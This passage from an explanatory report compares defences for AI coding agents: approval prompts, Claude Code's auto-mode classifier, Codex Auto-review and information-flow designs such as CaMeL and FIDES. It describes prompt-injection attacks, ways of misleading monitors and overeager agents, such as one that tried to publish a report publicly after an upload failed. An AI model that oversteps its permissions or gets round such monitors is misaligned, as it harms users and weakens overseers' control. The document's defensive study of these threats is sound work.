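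The effect of this guidance alone is unknown. The researchers kept a change to the instructions only if it improved the whole monitor on their development sessions, but both versions in their main comparison included the guidance. That comparison measures the effect of adding automatically generated hints to the session. Some hints link related steps, such as writing a file and running it much later. Others flag sensitive actions, such as changes to sudo rules. The rest come from a task contract, which a model produces by reading only the user's request and listing the operations the request permits. Ordinary code then compares the agent's actions with that list.

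The test used 620 benign sessions and 1,037 attacks that had been refined to fool monitors. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the hints improved recall for five of six cheap models, by up to 19 percentage points. The best recall was 51.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is a clear gain over the developer's rules, which had a ratio of 1 on the same kind of system administration. But if 1 session in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 970 would be for a real attack.

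The contracts helped less than one might expect from the results for stated scope. In a smaller test, removing all the hints based on them lowered recall from 51% to 45% for one model and raised it from 43% to 47% for another. This is probably because a contract drawn from the request can contain only what the user wrote, and in AmPermBench the request usually left out the deciding rule.

The hints were much better at finding suspicious steps than the judges were at assessing them. They flagged the attack step in about 90% of the attacks where the researchers knew which step it was. With the hints, the judges rarely overlooked an attack completely. In most of their remaining misses, they noticed the harmful action but accepted an innocent explanation for it or gave it too low a score.

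## Approval prompts and their automated replacement in Claude Code

Claude Code is the best documented case of a company using both kinds of monitor on ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it used to ask the user by default before every file write and shell command. Such a prompt is a precondition signal, because an agent can't delete a file or post a token to a stranger without writing a file or running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions. In this mode, a malice detector that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful or unauthorised.

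### Approving 97% of prompts

A prompt before every command misses almost no attacks, but it prevents harm only when the user refuses. The share of dangerous commands that it stops is

recall of the alarm × share of dangerous prompts that users refuse

The first factor is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the second.

Users approved 93% of prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. These rates alone don't prove that users had stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous. Better evidence that users approve out of habit is that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

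For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, which in effect adds a second stage of review. These are self-reports, and they probably overstate how careful people are.

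Careful reading doesn't always help, because a prompt shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run.

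Prompts also take time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or deny every action in a simulated day, and they spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user spends more than two hours answering prompts for each dangerous command.

### Rules that switched the prompts off

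Many users stopped answering some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or post a token. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

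OpenAI found the same habit among Codex users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launched another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

These rules work like the exclusion lists that network defenders write. A narrow rule that allows one test command prevents many false alarms and lets few dangerous commands run without a prompt. A rule that allows an interpreter prevents even more false alarms but also lets many dangerous commands through, and the user who writes it sees only that there are fewer prompts.

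The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may therefore be watching the work instead of answering prompts. Watching is reasonable for long edits, but a user cannot react in time to stop an agent from sending out an access token within a second.

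### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode judged the same commands, and Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

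| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

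The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm their own projects, so they might have been less careful than they would be in their own work. The study also measured only recall, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either side in these sessions.

People did much better in Yan's experiment. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised 18 simulated actions described in plain language, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Bad actions were common, the session was short and the descriptions were clear, any of which could explain the difference from the 13.6%.

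A second group in the experiment answered only the prompts that a model passed on to them. The model handled 8 actions itself and passed on 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These participants blocked only 53.9% of the out-of-scope actions even though 70% of their prompts were true alarms, so low precision can't be the reason. They seem to have approved actions that looked useful. For example, 37 of 44 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

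### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends an action through up to five steps:

1. **The user's rules.** Claude Code applies the user's rules for allowing, asking about or denying particular actions. It sets aside broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, as long as auto mode is on.
2. **Read-only tools.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, generally run without review.
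3. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without review, apart from edits to certain protected files, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them.
4. **A fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to the classifier. It first answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking".
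5. **A reasoning stage.** If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same input again, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.

Steps 2 and 3 rest on the claim that an agent must change or send something outside the project to do harm. This isn't quite true, since the unsafe edits that escaped review in Ji and colleagues' test were inside the project. Step 4 has high recall but raises many false alarms, and step 5 is a more selective malice detector. Steps 4 and 5 get the same text apart from the final instruction, so step 5 can reuse most of the computation from step 4.

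The classifier checks an action against a list of block rules, then exceptions, then what the user asked for. It is instructed to judge the real effect of a command. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to assess the script. It treats a chain of commands as one action.

In the stolen-token example, an exception permits the honest deployment and a block rule forbids the theft. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a remote code repository as trusted if the user configured it before the session started, but not if the agent adds it later. A hijacked agent therefore can't make the attacker's repository trusted by adding it.

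### What the classifier reads

In Anthropic's original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed everything else the agent wrote, because the agent could mislead the classifier by arguing that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a target belonged to the agent.

Claude Code also removes tool results from the classifier's input to keep planted instructions away from it. A separate probe scans the tool results and warns the agent when something looks like a prompt injection.

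Without the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier can't always trace a detail such as a job number to its source. Anthropic accepted this drawback after finding that including them lowered performance on its overeager test cases. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since restored some context to the classifier from sources that are harder for an attacker to control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a push would go to a public or a private repository, since a push that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

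### Error rates of the two stages

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

| | Real actions wrongly flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
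| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the classifier misses as many as it did among the 52 real cases. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Dangerous actions flagged, of 100 | Harmless actions flagged, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt before every action | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

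The reasoning stage dismisses about 95% of the false alarms it receives and about 11% of the true ones, which raises the likelihood ratio from 11 to about 200. Users who refuse 13.6% of dangerous prompts and 3% of harmless ones have a likelihood ratio of 4.5. That figure combines testers with ordinary users, many of whom refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, so it is only a rough guide.

In everyday coding, probably fewer than 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. At 1 in 10,000, the share of blocked actions that are dangerous falls to 2% with both stages, and at 1 in 100,000 it falls to 0.2%. Most of auto mode's blocks are therefore likely to be mistakes, even though it wrongly blocks only 1 harmless action in 250.

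In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Earlier tests found the same confusion between danger and permission in other checkers. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

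Later rules leave the classifier less room to interpret consent. According to the Anthropic documentation, an approval now has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. For some actions, including sending secrets to an outside party, approval has no effect, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These stricter rules should reduce misses but will also block some actions the user wanted.

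### What a false block costs

At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent. The fast filter alone would average 8.5 false blocks over the same number of actions, and almost every such session would have at least one.

Gusto, a payroll software firm, had results in the same range. Anthropic reports that about 10% of the firm's sessions from mid-May 2026 had at least one block. An error rate of 0.4% would produce that share if each session had about 26 reviewed actions. However, some of the blocks were presumably correct, and Gusto's version of the classifier was probably newer than the one in the March test.

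When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually just retries, so a hundred harmless actions lead to 0.4 retries on average and the user doesn't have to read anything. If a block ended the session instead, auto mode would ruin as many as a third of sessions with 100 reviewed actions. A prompt before each action would interrupt the user a hundred times. Much of auto mode's advantage comes from having the agent respond to alarms instead of the user, since at most 17% of its alarms are correct and a person who had to answer every one would soon lose patience.

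False blocks alone should rarely trigger the return to prompts. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, reaching the limit of twenty blocks would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, but can easily happen when the classifier misclassifies something about a company's systems and the agent keeps trying variants of the same legitimate step. Users can then approve the action, and an administrator can add the system to the trusted list.

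A retry can be harmful. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. A false block, like the failed upload, can lead an overeager agent to try something worse. Each refusal comes with an instruction not to work around it, but the classifier still has to check whatever the agent tries next.

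### How far the figures can be trusted

Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. The 17% miss rate, which counts against the product, is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may well miss a larger share of those.

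The false-positive rate comes from a larger sample, but it was calculated as if all 10,000 employee actions were harmless. If 1 in 1,000 was dangerous, about 8 of the 40 blocks were correct and the true rate was nearer 0.3%. A bigger uncertainty is that Anthropic's employees may work differently from its customers, who have other systems and habits. The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and the August article reports better recall but no updated false-positive rate.

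Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. These are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode would also look safer if the safety systems had flagged more of its harmless sessions. People who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work.

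In a held-out test by Apollo Research, a hardened version of the classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better solution. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a named tool before running the tests. The tool steals the data, and nothing in the command reveals this. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built tasks with harm hidden inside tools in much the same way. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, though the classifier was a different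 model.

Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice depends on careful reviewers doing better than the classifier. This is plausible, but the tester study measured typical reviewers and provides little evidence about careful ones.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. When the agent needs to do something outside those limits, it has to ask for approval, and a second agent answers in place of the user. The request to leave the sandbox is a precondition signal for any harm that the sandbox would prevent.

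Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user, so a person had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. Even if all 7 refusals were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous actions, only about 1 action in 1,300 would have been dangerous.

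OpenAI's published figures resemble Anthropic's, but the two companies measured different things:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools and most edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer reads tool results | No | Yes |
| Reviewer reads the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Refusals in real use | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
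| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data thefts | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Stops after | 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Auto-review's miss rate for overeager actions looks lower, but synthetic cases may be more obvious than real ones. The 0.7% miss rate covers only running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block. The 0.9% false-positive rate comes from requests that users had approved, so it would overstate the true rate if those users had approved dangerous requests out of habit.

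The main difference in design is that the reviewer can see tool results. This lets it find out where a job number came from, but also exposes it to planted text. OpenAI's own testers misled it into approving some commands it should have refused. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it does not check harmful actions within the sandbox.

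Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results measure the agents' resistance to injection more than the monitors' effectiveness. With the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. In Codex's unrestricted mode, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review appears to have prevented about two-thirds of them. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

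## Blocking a required step instead of raising an alarm

The sandbox around Codex prevents an agent from changing a protected file, whatever its reason for trying. If an attack requires a certain step, blocking that step prevents the attack, and nobody has to decide whether the agent is doing harm. Blocking a step causes no false alarms, but it also prevents all the honest work that needs the step. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot post a token to a stranger, but it cannot deploy an application either.

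### Three requirements for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things an agent must have before planted instructions can make it steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

One connector between agents and the code-hosting site GitHub provided all three. Anyone could post an issue (a bug report) in a public repository, the agent could read the user's private repositories, and it could publish what it found there in a proposed code change. Data can also leave in many other ways, such as through an image request or a link that the user clicks.

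Willison collected dozens of such exploits against products from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because attackers will look for the 5% that get through.

OpenAI offers this kind of fix as an option in ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that planted instructions can still reach the model, but the mode blocks the network requests that would carry data to an attacker. For example, in this mode ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as unnecessary for most users, presumably because most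 would miss the disabled features more than they would value the protection.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
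- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Property C is broader than Willison's external communication, so the rule also covers planted instructions to delete files or make payments. Meta gives an example of restricting each property:

| Restricted property | Agent | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Coding agent on a company's internal systems | It reads only material that has passed a filter on who wrote it |
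| B | Research assistant that browses the web | Its browser holds none of the user's logins |
| C | Travel assistant | A person confirms each booking, and it opens only addresses from trusted sources |

An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through a session. It could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted instructions would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send data out.

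If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. But the rule applies to a single session, so an agent that keeps notes could carry a planted instruction from a session with web access into a later one with access to private data.

### Labels on data

The Rule of Two restricts what an agent is able to do, even in sessions where it would never have combined the three properties. Information-flow control instead tracks the data an agent has actually used and stops only the calls that would complete a forbidden combination. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides it into three steps:

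1. **Label the data.** Each item gets an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it.
2. **Propagate the labels.** Anything derived from several items is untrusted if any of them is, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it.
3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

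For items x and y with permitted readers R(x) and R(y), the readers of anything derived from both are

R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an e-mail from Priya that contains unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking.

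*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The first permits a consequential tool call only if trusted data alone led to it. The second permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. For tools that send data, a designer can require a call to satisfy both policies or either one. If either is enough, users can deliberately share their own secrets, but planted text can't cause those secrets to be disclosed to unauthorized recipients.

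Labels can separate the theft of the access token from the honest deployment. Suppose the token's permitted readers are the user and the cloud provider, and the agent's context becomes untrusted once it reads the package documentation. Sending the token to the attacker's server then violates both the policy on readers and the policy on trusted context. Sending it to the provider satisfies the policy on readers. A check that accepts either policy therefore blocks the theft and allows the deployment, which the alarm on "token read, then data sent out" could not do. But it would also let the agent send the token to an attacker's storage account at the same provider, unless the label distinguished between accounts. Requiring both policies would block that theft, but it would also block the deployment because the agent's context is untrusted.

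### How CaMeL and FIDES plan with hidden data

A language model reads its whole context at once, so a single untrusted e-mail can make everything it does afterwards untrusted. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send him a reminder about a meeting:

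1. A planning model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The program fetches the e-mail and passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the address.
3. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the address against the policy. If the address is not a known, trusted one, it can ask the user.

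Text in the e-mail cannot add a step, because the planning model has already written the program. But the text could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. Willison's 2023 design, which also used two models, had this weakness. CaMeL's remedy is the check in step 4.

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the contents itself, but its context then becomes untrusted and FIDES restricts its later tool calls. A policy may make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit, though the attacker can still choose which answer the agent gets.

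Hiding data from an agent works well if the agent can choose its steps without reading the data, as when a user wants three e-mails forwarded. It works badly for a request such as "complete the tasks due today", where the data determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent.

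### How many tasks the agents still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, both using GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, with a simple average of the four environments:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
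| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against either agent once checks were added. This is partly because the researchers labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker can write to.

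With its checks on, FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. About 24 of those points were lost even with the checks off, mostly because GPT-4o was poor at working with hidden variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the loss without checks fell to about 6 points. Better models should therefore recover much of the loss, but they cannot complete a banking task that the policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

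Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest on AgentDojo and likely to shrink as models get better at planning. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a rival system whose developers had to adapt CaMeL for the test, so CaMeL's result may be too low.

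The drawbacks are greater when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover screens that the planning model never receives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The paper's version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

### Comparing with an agent that asks permission

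Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that these comparisons are unfair. The ordinary agent's score assumes that it can take any consequential action, whereas in practice many agents ask a person first. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents could complete without approval, when the ordinary agent needed it for every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the shares were:

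- 24.3% for the ordinary agent
- 35.5% for the ordinary agent with labels
- 50.1% for FIDES
- 59.1% for Prudentia, the researchers' extension of FIDES

Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid calls that would be blocked. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an untrusted document. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten, but if the user vouches for the e-mail carelessly, its contents can steer all ten actions.

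Information-flow control therefore helps a company that would otherwise ask a person to approve every action, but it restricts one that would otherwise let its agents run freely. A company that would otherwise use a malice detector, such as Claude Code's classifier, gives up some functionality in exchange for a guarantee against certain attacks.

Hiding untrusted text can even help an agent finish its work. In a test on simulated websites, Prudentia raised GPT-4o's completion rate on a copy of GitLab from 64.6% to 75.0%, because planted instructions no longer interfered with the planning model. But every case in that test contained an attack, so the benefit would be negligible if only 1 session in 10,000 did.

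### Labels for shell commands

Labels are harder to apply to a shell, because a short command can start a program that reads or sends almost anything. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a shell that records which files and websites a command reads while it runs. The shell holds back file changes and outgoing requests until they pass the policy check.

They tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, running each three times. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker completely controls the model's output once it has read the planted text. With nobody available to approve actions, the results were:

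| Defence | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files and little network access | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels that treat all shell output as untrusted and secret | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
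| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

FLOWSH completed far more tasks than the cruder labels, and neither let an attack through. More accurate labels can therefore reduce the number of tasks lost to blocking without letting in more attacks, unlike most exclusions from an alarm. Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to security policy. In a second test, which allowed approvals, 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed because FLOWSH ends every background process when a command finishes.

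Approvals raised FLOWSH's completion rate on office tasks to 88.2%, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the lax sandbox. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first request was for the attack itself. This test used an ideal approver that refused every attack, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The guarantee therefore no longer holds once a person can override a block.

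### The benign frequency as lost work

Nearly all of the office work that FLOWSH blocked combined untrusted and confidential data:

| Data the task needs | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted and confidential | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 2.5 |
| Any other combination | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0 |

The benign frequency q therefore matters for blocking too, where it is the share of honest sessions that the system refuses or sends to a person. Stopping only sessions that meet all three of Willison's conditions lowers q without letting more thefts through, but it still stops honest tasks that need all three. Such tasks made up about half of the office runs, if needing both kinds of data is a fair proxy for needing all three conditions. Kim and colleagues chose the tasks, so the share in real office work could be quite different.

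If a block stops every theft, it is worthwhile when

π × L ≥ (1 − π) × q × V

where L is the loss from a theft and V is the value of an honest session that the block prevents. Suppose again that a theft costs $10,000 and 1 session in 10,000 is a theft. The block then saves $1 per session on average. If a lost honest session costs $20, blocking is worthwhile only if q is at most 5%. At q = 0.3, it would cost $6 per session.

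Asking a person costs less but also saves less. At eight seconds per prompt and $60 an hour, 2.5 prompts cost about 33 cents, or 10 cents per session when q is 0.3. A user who refuses 13.6% of dangerous prompts saves about 14 cents per session, only about 4 cents more than the prompts cost.

A company can lower q by dividing up its work. In Microsoft's GitHub example, an agent runs freely if it uses only public repositories or only private ones, and the policy stops it only when it has read both and tries to post publicly.

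Many of the most useful agents can't avoid the combination, though. An e-mail assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to the user's mailbox and sends replies. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses won't fit its rule, such as background work with nobody present to approve it. It hopes that agents overseeing other agents can eventually give that approval. That would bring back a malice detector, but only for sessions that meet all three conditions.

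### Labels that spread

Another objection is that labels accumulate until every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion."

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents to see whether a better arrangement could prevent this. Most of their experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, and an agent that received sensitive data kept the label permanently. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But labels still spread under the best possible arrangement, so the researchers concluded that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. The simulation used no language models, and its random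 tasks may not resemble real ones.

One solution, used by FIDES, is to hide data in variables. *APPA* (2026) keeps strict labels but moves risky work into isolated branches when needed, so that the main agent can continue. It also describes an alternative that propagates labels only from inputs that seem to have influenced the model's output. This blocks legitimate work less often, but a wrong estimate of influence could let an attack through.

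### Harm that the policies permit

These designs do little to stop an agent from misusing access it already has. Kolluri and colleagues assume the user, planning model and tools are trustworthy, and exclude hallucinations and misunderstood requests from their scope. They acknowledge that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

Overeager agents caused most of the real incidents described earlier, and they may never read anything untrusted. An agent can search configuration files for spare tokens in a trusted context, and if the policy accepts either a trusted context or permitted readers, it could even upload a token to an outside server. Requiring permitted readers every time would stop the upload, but it would also stop users from deliberately sharing confidential information. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a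 valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. A statement of scope can establish this if it is more specific than a list of tools.

Attackers can also work within the policies. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Foerster and colleagues used fake cookie notices to make an agent follow a branch of its own plan that led to an attacker's website. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer part of a secret. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee impractical because, under it, an agent that had read anything secret could take almost no visible action.

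CaMeL's designers acknowledge that it does not fully solve prompt injection and that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who admires the design, is nervous about this requirement because he struggles to write access policies even after two decades in application security. Microsoft has tried to reduce the work by building default policies for selected GitHub tools into an experimental version of its coding agent, Copilot CLI.
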